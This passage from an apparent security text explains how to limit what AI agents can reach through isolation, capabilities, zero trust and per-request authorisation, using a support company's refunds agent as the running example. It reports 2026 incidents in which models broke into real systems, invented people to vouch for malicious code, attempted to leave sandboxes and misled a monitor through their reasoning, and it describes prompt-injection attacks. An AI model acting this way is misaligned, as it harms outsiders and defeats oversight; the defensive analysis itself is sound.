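Shared infrastructure can also expose data when no agent is compromised. Asana, which makes project management software for teams, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers' AI applications could read their Asana data. On 4 June it found a bug in the server and took it offline. There had been no outside attack, but UpGuard (2025) quotes Asana's warning that the bug could have exposed information from a customer's account "to other Asana MCP users".

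The information at risk included tasks, project details, comments and uploaded files. Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* says the platform leaked data for a month, which is about the longest the exposure could have lasted given the launch date. Asana's wording does not make clear whether anyone saw another company's data. Lyons, of The Register, reported that the server returned after nearly two weeks of downtime.

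A supplier typically runs one copy of such a service for all its customers and relies on its code to attach the right customer to every lookup. One mistake in that code can affect every customer. Running a separate copy and a separate database for each customer would contain the mistake, but the supplier would then have to run and update a thousand copies. It is cheaper to have the database itself check which customer each query is for, so that an error in the server's code alone can't expose anything.

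Customers couldn't make either change to Asana's server, but they could limit the risk by choosing which account to connect, because the exposure extended only to what that account could see. A company that connected an account with access to two projects had less at risk than one that connected an administrator's account.

### Agyn: separate containers, certificates and secrets

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform with several of these separations built in. The platform runs on Kubernetes, widely used software for managing containers across many machines. If the support company used it for the refunds agent, a conversation would go as follows.

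1. A customer starts a conversation. Agyn creates a new instance of the agent for it and issues the instance its own certificate, a signed digital identity.
2. The program that drives the model runs in one container. Each tool server runs in another, with its own files and processes.
3. Agyn puts each secret only in the container that needs it. The payments token goes to the payments tool's container and never to the model's.
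4. When the agent contacts one of the platform's services, the two sides check each other's certificates before any application code runs. Agyn's rules list the services that this agent may reach and refuse everything else.
5. After five minutes without activity, by default, Agyn stops the containers and deletes the instance's network identity. It keeps the agent's files and the conversation, and attaches them again when the next message arrives.

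This design gives every instance its own identity, so instances don't share a service account. It also protects the token if a customer persuades the model to reveal everything it can read. But a prompt injection could still make the model request a refund through the payments tool.

Agyn only partly closes the other routes. Because it keeps an agent's files between sessions, an instruction planted in them survives the shutdown. Benkovich and Valkov claim that a compromised tool server has "no view of the agent" or of the other tool servers. That is true of files and processes but seems too strong for network connections, because an instance's containers share the loopback address. If the payments tool accepts any call over loopback, a hijacked email tool in the same instance may be able to call it. Agyn also leaves protection against kernel flaws to whoever configures the machines. On an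 ordinary Kubernetes installation, containers on the same machine share a kernel, as they did in the July attack on OpenAI's systems.

Agyn, the platform that implements these separations, is available to install, but Benkovich and Valkov report no attacks on it and no measurements of the time or memory it adds. Their evaluation is a table that compares Agyn with four other platforms on seven features, and only Agyn has all seven. They chose the features and graded the platforms themselves, and they use the same symbol for partial support and unknown status. They also list unfinished work, including narrower rules on who can connect to each exposed service and a hard limit on spending.

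The support company could fill some of the gap in the evidence by running its own test. Its staff could put a fake payments token in one tool's container, take control of another container in the same instance, and try to read the token or call the payments tool. They could then repeat the test from a second agent on the same machine, and measure how much longer a refund takes with the containers than without them.

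## Why a threat model cannot rest on the recipient's intentions

The staff who run that test mean no harm, but if they can read the fake token from another container, an intruder could read a real one. Their motives don't affect what the container lets through. Even so, owners often give a long-serving employee, a reputable supplier or a well-behaved AI model more access than the work requires, because they trust it. The argument against this has three premises and a conclusion.

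1. Access works the same whoever uses it and for whatever purpose. The payments service pays out £40 on a valid request with a valid token, whether the sender is an honest employee, a thief or someone who misread the order.
2. Nobody can verify intentions at the moment of use. The payments service receives a token and a request, and neither reveals why the sender wants the money paid.
3. Intentions can change after the owner grants access, and other people can override them.
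4. Protection therefore has to hold whatever the holder intends.

The argument depends most on the first premise. If the company could read the mind of everyone who used its systems, and honest people always stayed honest, the second and third premises would be false, and the company could turn away every thief and crooked employee. It would still lose money when a customer tricked an honest employee into approving a refund, because that employee means to help.

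Anyone who may approve refunds can approve a wrong one, so protection "holds" if the worst a permission holder could do stays within a loss the owner can bear. If each support employee can approve at most £500 of refunds a day, and someone checks the accounts every morning, a thoroughly dishonest employee costs the company about £500.

### How a well-meaning recipient causes harm

Credential theft is the most familiar way for an attacker to gain a trusted recipient's access, as in the Salesloft Drift case. When attackers stole METR's API key, they used a substantial amount of its credits, and METR's good intentions as an evaluator did not limit what they could do with the key.

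A recipient can also act on a lie, for instance when a caller posing as a customer persuades staff to change the address on an account. Recipients may also knowingly misuse access under compulsion, such as when a court orders a supplier to hand over a customer's emails or a blackmailer threatens an employee. Even without an adversary, someone can type £400 instead of £40 by mistake. Access can also pass to someone the owner never vetted, when a new employee takes over an old login or a larger firm buys the supplier.

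Limiting what the credential can do reduces the loss from deception, court orders, theft and typing mistakes. Training helps against deception but not against a court order, and a second login factor makes theft harder but won't catch a typing mistake.

### Hardy's compiler

Programs can be well-meaning recipients too, in the sense that they do exactly what their programmers intended. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) describes, with some inessential details changed, an accident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

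1. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. Tymshare's staff wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they made the compiler record them in a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave it permission to write to the files in that directory.
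3. The same directory held the company's billing records.
4. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and allowed it. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy doesn't say whether the user meant any harm, and the loss and the repair would be the same either way. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became unsafe when somebody later gave the compiler an extra permission. From then on the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and could not specify to the operating system which one it was using for a particular file.

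Hardy rejects the obvious fix of making the compiler check file names, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some people had good reason to send output there. Tymshare instead added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution is the capability, a token that identifies an object and gives permission to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the output file. A user without access to the billing records would have no capability to supply for them.

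The accounts agent can make the same mistake when it reads a hostile email.

| | Tymshare | Support host |
|---|---|---|
| Person without the authority | User of the compiler | Sender of the email |
| What that person supplies | Name of the billing file | Instruction to send out another customer's record |
| Deputy | Compiler | Accounts agent |
| Deputy's own authority | Permission to write in SYSX | Token for the whole customer database |
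| System that accepts the request | Operating system | Customer database |
| Harm | Lost billing records | A stranger gets the customer's record |

A capability would help here as well. If the agent started each conversation with permission for only that customer's record, it couldn't fetch anyone else's. But an agent is harder to protect than a compiler. Tymshare's compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so its programmers knew which authority each write should use, whereas an agent's model reads everything as one run of text. Even with a capability for a single record, the agent could email it to an address in the planted text.

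### 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute

An owner may hope that a sufficiently well-behaved model won't need such limits. The second premise also looks weaker for agents than for people. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer can change the evidence in a record and replay the model from any point, which nobody can do with an employee. Two sets of incidents in 2026 tested this.

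The first took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models on two cyber ranges, or simulated networks. AISI isolated the agents from its own systems but deliberately gave them internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

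| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for the code. A human reviewer rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

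The 21 per cent figure (nine of 43 runs) isn't a general rate for Mythos 5. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and the runs weren't independent because later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

The runs also leave the question of intent open. AISI never told the agents to deceive anyone, and it attributes the deception to their persistence with a hard task. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution, but agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not establish when, or to what extent, the agent understood that its targets were real. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and no filters. Those conditions explain how the agents were able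 to attack better than they explain why the agents did so. Five other models took no such action in 44 runs, although this may be because they were less capable.

Later work makes an innocent misunderstanding a less likely explanation. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports on two analyses from 23 October. AISI found that Mythos 5 carried on when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. This shows that the information was not enough to stop it, though a replay with added information can't establish what the model registered the first time. Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the record, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

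### Anthropic's evaluation breaches

Anthropic disclosed the second set of incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, at three organisations. In September it added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs.

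The three models in the July disclosure gave quite different accounts of what they were doing.

- *Claude Opus 4.7* recognised in all four of its runs that its target was a real company. It treated the company as part of the exercise and carried on.
- *Claude Mythos 5* published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It wrote in its reasoning that the internet around it was simulated.
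- *An internal research model* also treated its targets as simulated at first. It stopped when it concluded that one was real, but by then it had already broken in.

An observer who knew only the three models' reasoning would have judged each very differently, yet all three got into somebody's systems using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. That barrier would have worked against all three models, whatever they believed about their targets.

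Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers want), largely because the models had described their targets as simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written. Its investigators had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1 per cent of the time.

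The investigators also replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, with stronger hints that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. It abandoned the original route only when a message stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. In AISI's exercise, an equally plain statement about a real person did not stop it. An owner therefore can't rely on a warning to stop even the same model in a new situation.

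These findings support the second premise. A model's written reasoning is evidence about its intentions, but it can mislead both people and programs that read it. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 record, and the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions because references to a simulation in the reasoning led it to classify the activity as allowed. When the investigators removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

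Another test bears on the third premise. Investigators reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent after three more turns. The model's own recent activity was enough to weaken the reminder's effect, without anyone overriding it.

These incidents don't show that the models wanted to hurt anyone. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, and it thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls it "genie behavior", a term that fits a system that pursues its task and ignores limits the user took for granted. For a system's owner, this is hardly more reassuring than malice, and screening for hostile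 aims would not have caught any of these models.

### Trust, vetting and the law

Organisations can't run without trust. The support company couldn't have a second person check every address correction, and its staff would resent the attempt. But it can give access to people it trusts and still limit how much it would lose if it trusted the wrong person. Many firms require two signatures on a large payment, and few employees take this as an accusation.

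Some jobs are hard to limit in this way. The administrator who maintains the customer database may need to read and change all of it. The company can keep backups that the administrator can't delete and store the logs on another machine, but the administrator could still copy every record. The company therefore depends partly on the administrator's character, and should keep the number of such jobs small.

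Intentions are also useful evidence about where trouble is likely. Let *m* be the yearly chance that a holder deliberately misuses access, *e* the chance of harm in some other way, such as theft or error, and *L* the loss if either happens. If the two are independent, the expected yearly loss is

$$L\,[1-(1-m)(1-e)]$$

The figures in this table are invented, with *e* at 3 per cent throughout.

| Holder | *m* | *L* | Expected yearly loss |
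|---|---|---|---|
| Unvetted stranger | 10% | £200,000 | £25,400 |
| Vetted employee | 0.5% | £200,000 | £6,970 |
| Employee who would never misuse access | 0% | £200,000 | £6,000 |
| Vetted employee with limited access | 0.5% | £10,000 | £349 |

On these figures, vetting is well worth doing because it removes nearly three-quarters of the stranger's expected loss. Perfect vetting would save less than £1,000 more, because the remaining risk has little to do with the employee's motives. Limiting access would save more than £6,600.

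Much like vetting, the law deters people who expect to be identified and have something to lose. A thief in another country with an employee's token may have little to fear, and an employee who has been tricked doesn't know they are doing anything wrong. Deterrence also needs records of who did what, which a shared service account can't provide. No court can punish an agent, but it may be able to hold the owner or developer liable, which gives them a reason to limit what the agent can reach.

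### Better-aligned models

Measurements support the alignment objection. After the breaches, Anthropic built two simulated tests and ran its models through them. It counted runs with a severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in a capture-the-flag exercise. It also counted attempts to escape the sandbox during ordinary coding tasks.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
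|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newer models did much better, and an owner who can choose should prefer them. The rates of bad behaviour are probably higher than in normal work, because the testing program tried to provoke it. The models were also correct when they concluded that the setting was simulated, which makes their actions harder to interpret. Still, Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but took a severely harmful action in a third of the other runs, so good conduct in one kind of task is weak evidence of good conduct in another. Anthropic's checks before release also had not revealed misalignment this severe in Mythos 5.

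Owners have little control over how a supplier balances alignment against other qualities. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of working around it. Anthropic released the version without those tasks, partly because its employees found that version much more usable, and now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. A customer deciding how much access to give Mythos 5 would not have known any of this.

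Even a very low rate of misbehaviour leads to regular incidents when agents handle many tasks. If the support company's agents handle 2,000 tasks a week and go badly wrong in one task in 10,000, they cause about ten incidents a year. A model with half the error rate would reduce this to five, and limiting each agent's access would reduce the damage from each incident. Total damage is the number of incidents multiplied by the average damage per incident, so the owner gains from having both measures.

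Anthropic also argues that a model's conduct matters because barriers can fail, as the one around its exercises did, and conduct may then be the only safeguard left. The internal research model did stop by itself, but it continued the attack in most replays, so its restraint may have been luck. This is a good reason to keep working on alignment. It doesn't weaken the case against relying on intent alone, because good conduct matters most as a backup when other safeguards fail.

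### The user's stated task

An authorisation system can ignore an agent's intentions and still check each request against the task the user set. If a customer asks for a refund on order 1182, the payments service can refuse a request from the agent that concerns order 1183, whatever the agent's reason for making it.

The customer might lie, for example by claiming that a kettle arrived broken, so a stated task should only narrow access within what the customer may already ask for. A false claim about order 1182 could then cost the company the price of that order, but it would not give access to another customer's record. Somebody still has to check whether the claim is true.

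The statement also has to come from the user through a channel that an attacker can't write to, and the system should record it before the agent reads any outside material. The system can't rely on the agent's own account of its task, since a planted instruction may have shaped it. The same applies to systems that go further and compute an agent's permissions from the user's task.

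## Zero trust and the decision on each request

To check each request against a recorded task, the support company needs a component that every request must pass through and no agent can alter. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, calls such a component a reference monitor. It stands between the programs on a computer and the files and devices they try to use, and must meet three conditions.

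- *Always invoked.* Every attempt at access goes through it.
- *Tamper-proof.* No program that it controls can change it.
- *Verifiable.* It is small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the design principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object. They noted that this depends on reliably identifying the source of each request. They also advised scepticism about reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the permission may have changed since.

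For decades, most company networks checked people only at the edge. A firewall blocked outsiders, but anyone who got past it could reach many internal systems. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) compares this to an airport, where passengers go through security once and then move freely around the boarding area. In a zero trust design, network location and earlier approval are never enough to gain access.

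Google built an early large example, BeyondCorp, after intruders broke into its corporate network in 2009. Ward and Beyer of Google described it in 2014. Employees reach internal applications through a proxy on the open internet, and being in a Google office gives them no extra access. For each request, the proxy checks the user, the user's groups, the device's certificate and the device's entry in Google's inventory, so a stolen password doesn't give access from an unknown laptop.

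### NIST's tenets and components

Special Publication 800-207, which Rose and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now the usual reference on zero trust. It defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate "least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the owner treats as already compromised. It also lists seven tenets, which it describes as an ideal that few organisations will fully reach.

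1. Every data source and computing service is a resource to protect.
2. All communication must be secure, and a place on the company's own network earns no trust.
3. The owner grants access to individual resources for one session at a time, with the least privilege that the task needs.
4. Each decision depends on current facts, such as the requester's identity, the state of the device, the time and any unusual behaviour.
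5. The owner monitors the security of every device and program, and may refuse those with known flaws.
6. The system authenticates and authorises before it allows access, and keeps reassessing afterwards.
7. The owner collects information about devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve the rules.

The two main components are a policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point, which blocks the request or lets it through. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which applies the rules and logs the result, and a policy administrator, which tells the enforcement point to open or close the connection. These components communicate over a separate network that ordinary programs can't reach.

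The definition and the tenet about sessions don't quite agree. A session is a connection that may carry many requests, and Rose and colleagues accept that the owner may have evaluated the requester only "sometime recently". But they expect renewed checks during a session, for example after a set time, when the requester asks for a new resource or when it behaves oddly. A 2023 draft of NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* describes a similar system that evaluates a request, creates a session and then continuously reassesses the risk.

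This compromise is reasonable for a person reading documents, but an agent might look up a hundred records in one session with the customer database and read a planted instruction halfway through. Its identity, certificate and machine would stay the same, so a reassessment based on them would not detect the problem. A company can follow the tenet on sessions and still never check an individual refund. An owner who buys a "zero trust" product should therefore ask which events trigger a new decision.

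A design from the telecoms company Ericsson shows that per-request checks are compatible with the NIST tenets. *Authorization of Knowledge-base Agents in an Intent-based Management Function* (Abdelrazek, Karaçay and Orlić, 2025) cites the tenet on sessions, but the system it describes authorises every query that a network-management agent sends to a shared knowledge base. The system denies access by default, and agents can't inherit permissions. If an agent sends a query outside its profile, the system ends the session and removes the agent's own data from the knowledge base. This would contain a hijacked agent quickly, but one harmless mistake could also stop an agent that the network needs.

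### One refund, from request to log

Suppose a customer logs in to the support company's website and fills in a form asking for a refund on order 1182, a £40 kettle.

1. The website records the task before any agent reads anything: this customer, order 1182, at most £40, valid for one hour.
2. The refunds agent's model reads the request and produces a call to the refund tool.
3. The call goes to a gateway in front of the payments service. The gateway is the enforcement point. It checks the agent's certificate, holds the call and sends a description of it to the decision point.
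4. The decision point fetches the task and the order from the company's own records, applies the rules and answers "allow".
5. The decision point logs the request, the task, the rule that applied and the result.
6. The gateway passes the call to the payments service, which pays the customer.

The agent should have no write access to this log, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend. Surapani and colleagues also suggest chaining the entries, so that each contains a hash of the one before. An intruder who changed or deleted an old entry would break the chain, and staff could detect the break.

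Suppose the agent also reads a courier's delivery note in which an attacker has planted an instruction to refund order 1183, a £90 mixer that another customer bought. The table shows, for both requests, the inputs that Surapani and colleagues think a decision needs.

| Input | Refund on order 1182 | Refund on order 1183 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of principals | Customer 507, the company, the refunds agent | The same |
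| Operation | Issue a refund | Issue a refund |
| Object | Order 1182, bought by customer 507 | Order 1183, bought by customer 622 |
| Arguments | £40 | £90 |
| Delegated scope | Order 1182, at most £40 | The same |
| Time | 2 minutes after the form | 5 minutes after the form |
| Origin of the content behind the call | The customer's form | A courier's delivery note |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

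The company could write its rule in Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refunds",
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  resource == context.task.order &&
  resource.customer == context.task.customer &&
  !resource.refunded &&
  context.pence <= context.task.maxPence &&
  context.now < context.task.expires &&
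  (!context.readOutsideText || context.staffApproved)
};
```

The part before `when` limits the rule to the refunds agent, the refund operation and orders. The conditions require that the order is the one in the task, belongs to the customer who asked and hasn't been refunded yet, that the amount is within the limit, and that the task hasn't expired. The check on the customer catches someone who types another person's order number into the form. The last line requires staff approval if the model has read text from anyone other than this customer or the company.

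Cedar denies any request that no rule permits. The request for order 1183 fails on the order, the customer, the amount and the missing approval, and any one of these would have been enough to deny it, so the decision point doesn't need to detect that the delivery note is malicious.

Surapani and colleagues make the same point with a calendar assistant. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The system refuses both the salary lookup and the email, because the user delegated only the reading of the calendar. The user can then confirm the refusal, approve the action once or narrow its scope. Because the user sees the specific action and why the system stopped it, this is much more informative than a bare "Allow this action?" prompt.

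Surapani and colleagues warn that if the software can't reliably establish facts such as the sensitivity of a record or the origin of a text, the decision point will either refuse too many requests or rely on information from the model it is supposed to control. The program around the refunds agent's model should therefore set `readOutsideText`. It can do this crudely, by marking the conversation as soon as the model opens text from an outsider. The drawback is that staff would have to approve every refund for which the agent had read a delivery note, even a harmless one.

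Some commercial platforms check every call, but against fewer facts. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, each call goes through Amazon's permission system, which checks whether the agent's role may use a particular function. According to Surapani and colleagues, the agent's credential doesn't include the user's task. If the refunds agent's role allowed refunds in general, that check alone would let the refund on order 1183 through. Complete mediation guarantees that every call is checked, but the owner still has to make sure it is checked against the right facts.

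### The stale "allow"

The agencies' May 2026 guidance warns that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision. It illustrates this with an invented organisation much like the support company.

The organisation uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and retrieve account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker later compromises the component. The agent still relies on cached authorisation decisions, so the attacker can use sensitive account-management functions. Because the organisation's agents are poorly separated, the attacker can also reach the ones that handle billing and refunds, and does so.

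The guidance attributes the problem to several faults, and checking each request would not fix all of them. Suppose the system starts at 9:00, an attacker takes over a component at 10:00, and staff discover this and withdraw the component's permission at 11:00. If the system checks permission only at start-up, the attacker keeps access until somebody restarts it, whereas a check on each request ends access at 11:00. But between 10:00 and 11:00 the component is still on the list of permitted callers, so a per-request check that only consults this list would still approve the attacker's requests.

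The rule would do better in that hour only if it depended on something the attacker can't change. If the decision point also requires a recorded task from a customer who wants an account changed, the hijacked component can't change accounts at will. Reviewing the component's privileges before installation would have helped even more, since a scheduling component probably needs no access to account functions.

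The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a central policy decision point that verifies identity and authorisation for each request.

- Give each agent its own cryptographic identity, keep a register of approved agents and refuse any agent or key that isn't on it.
- Require a fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call, and issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them.
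- Stop agents from changing their own privileges.
- Require human approval for high-impact actions, and let the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are.
- Configure agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the refunds agent, which handles money and personal data, however well the company checked its requests. Many companies will ignore this advice because agents limited to such tasks are much less useful. But it shows that the six government agencies have little confidence in current safeguards.

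### Where the enforcement point has to stand

A manipulated model will use any route to a tool that its environment leaves open. The position of the enforcement point determines whether such a route exists and how much information about the call the decision point can receive. Surapani and colleagues compare six positions for the enforcement point.

| Position | What it can judge | Main weakness |
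|---|---|---|
| Guard next to the model | Tool name and arguments | Misses calls that take another route |
| Guard in the program that runs the agent | The task, the steps so far and other agents' calls | Works only with that program |
| Wrapper around the tool | Arguments of each call | Can't see a tool's hidden side effects |
| Gateway in front of the service | Operation, object and token | May not know the task or what the model has read |
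| Sandbox around the agent | Files, network and processes | Can't tell a proper email from an improper one |
| The service itself | Operation and object | Often sees only who holds the credential |

Placing a guard closer to the resource and further from the model makes it harder to bypass but gives it less information about the task. In the calendar example, a guard next to the model could block the email, but a second agent with its own connection to the email tool would bypass it. A gateway in front of the email service would check both agents' emails, but without information about the task it would have to refuse all outside emails or let this one through. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks.

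The support company avoids part of this trade-off because its website stores the task where the decision point can read it. The gateway can therefore sit in front of the payments service and still enforce the limit of £40 on order 1182. It needs only one input from the agent's side, which is whether the model has read outside text. A hijacked package inside the agent's process could falsify that input, so the consequences of a wrong value have to be tolerable. They are tolerable here because the worst result is an unapproved refund of £40 to the customer who asked for one.

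Four arrangements are needed to meet Anderson's conditions for this gateway.

1. The gateway holds the payments token, and the agent never receives it.
2. The payments service accepts connections only from the gateway.
3. The gateway and decision point run on a separate machine, under accounts that no agent can use.
4. Only named staff can change the rules, and they test each change before it takes effect.

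Without the separate token and the connection rule, the agent could call the payments service directly. Without the separate machine, an attacker who took over the agent might switch off the check, as one could in the four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined. Staff can test the arrangement from inside the refunds agent's container by trying to call the payments service, edit a rule and stop the gateway. All three attempts should fail.

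The gateway must also be close to what it protects. Rose and colleagues call the area behind an enforcement point an implicit trust zone, like the airport's boarding area, and advise making it as small as possible. A single gateway at the edge of the support host would check traffic from the internet but none of the traffic between the three agents.

### The delay that each decision adds

Surapani and colleagues note that a firewall or database can check a permission in microseconds. They estimate that a decision about an agent's task, its chain of principals and the origin of its arguments may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, but they did not measure these times. An agent may make dozens to hundreds of tool calls in one session, and checking 100 calls at 200 milliseconds each would add 20 seconds.

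Google's Zanzibar system decides who may see or change items in Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and many other Google services. Pang and colleagues reported in 2019 that it handled millions of authorisation requests a second and answered 95 per cent of them within 10 milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds each, 100 decisions would add one second to an agent's task. Few people would notice this delay, because the model often takes seconds to produce each step.

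An agent that makes 100 calls will probably meet some of the slower answers, though. If 5 per cent of decisions take longer than 10 milliseconds and the delays are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

This matters if one slow answer takes several seconds, so an owner should measure the slowest decisions as well as the typical ones.

Zanzibar's figures apply only partly to agents. Zanzibar checks relationships, such as whether a user belongs to a group that may read a document, but not whether planted text prompted the request. The refund rule should still be fast, since it compares a few stored values. A decision point that used another language model to check whether a request fits the customer's task would be much slower.

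Human approval causes the longest delays. If staff take 20 minutes to approve a refund, the decision point's processing time is irrelevant. Frequent approval requests also weaken security, because staff who see too many start approving them mechanically. The company might therefore let the decision point allow refunds under £20 even if the agent has read a delivery note, and keep human approval for larger amounts.

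### Caching and the window it reopens

An enforcement point can save time by caching, that is, storing a decision and reusing it for similar requests. This recreates the stale "allow" on a smaller scale. If the gateway keeps a decision for *L* seconds and an agent makes *r* requests a second, the number of requests it may wrongly let through after staff withdraw a permission is at most

$$rL$$

Suppose the gateway caches its decision that the refunds agent may issue refunds of up to £40, and an attacker hijacks the agent and makes it request one every second. If the gateway keeps the decision for five minutes, up to 300 refunds worth £12,000 could go out after staff withdraw the permission. If it keeps the decision for 10 seconds, up to 10 refunds worth £400 could go out.

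That cached decision is also too broad, because it omits the order and the task. A safe cache must distinguish requests by every fact the rule uses. If the gateway stored only the agent and the operation, an "allow" for £40 on order 1182 would also cover £90 on order 1183. Once the cache includes the order and the amount, it would almost never be useful for refunds, since the company seldom has a reason to repeat one. Reusing the decision would also be harmful, because the first payment changes the order's status to refunded, and the cached "allow" would then permit a second refund that the rule would deny.

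Checking each request afresh doesn't fully prevent double refunds. If two refund requests for the same order arrive at the same moment, the decision point may approve both before the payments service records the first. The payments service should itself refuse a second refund on the same order.

Caching is more useful for repeated reads, such as when the orders agent checks one delivery several times in a conversation. The decision point can also send the gateway a message to discard cached decisions when a permission changes, with a short expiry time in case the message is lost.

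Google accepts that Zanzibar, which uses caches, normally works from slightly old permission data. Old data is especially harmful when it exposes new content to someone who has already lost access. For example, if Alice removes Bob from a shared folder and Charlie then adds a document to it, a check against the old list would let Bob read that document. To prevent this, Zanzibar lets an application store a marker with each version of a document, and any later check must use permission data at least as recent as that marker. The support company could similarly require permission data no older than the customer's task.

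### When the decision service is down

If the decision point stops responding, the gateway can either deny every request or allow every request. Rose and colleagues warn that an operational error could make these components unreachable and stop a whole organisation from working, and they suggest running copies in several locations. Pang and colleagues reported that Zanzibar was available more than 99.999 per cent of the time over three years, or less than about five minutes of downtime a year. A small company's service might be available 99.9 per cent of the time, or nearly nine hours of downtime a year.

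For refunds, denying is clearly better. A customer who waits an extra hour for £40 loses little, and the gateway can keep the request and retry it when the service returns. If the gateway allowed everything, the company would have no limit on refunds for nine hours a year, and an attacker might be able to choose when those hours fell by causing the failure.

Other requests can follow different rules. The orders agent could continue to tell customers the company's general delivery times, which are public. It could also use recent cached decisions to read the order that a customer is already discussing, if the company accepts the longer window. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners supports both parts of this approach. It recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people, and that systems keep some functions running during a failure.

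Staff must be able to stop an agent even when the decision service is down, so their way of cancelling the agent's access should not depend on that service.

Missing information can stop legitimate work, just as an outage can. Rose and colleagues expect a decision point to refuse legitimate requests when it has incomplete information about an organisation's users, devices and processes. The support company could first run its rules in a trial mode that logs decisions without blocking anything, then correct any rules that would have refused genuine refunds. The trial should have an end date because it offers no protection.

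### The attack surface score after these changes

If prompt injection lowers the effort needed to reach the three tools to 2, the support host's attack surface score is 6.5. The next table adds per-request authorisation, again with invented scores.

| Contribution | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Three tools | 3 × 2/2 = 3.0 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 |
| Administrative interface | 5/2 = 2.5 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
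| Email package | 2/2 = 1.0 | 2/2 = 1.0 |
| Interface for changing the rules | None | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| **Total** | **6.5** | **5.0** |

The tools' damage score falls from 2 to 1 because a manipulated agent can now affect only the customer and order in the current task. Their effort score stays at 2 because customers and couriers can still write to the agent and the model is as easy to mislead as before. The untrusted data items also stay the same, since the agent still has to read delivery notes and stored complaints.

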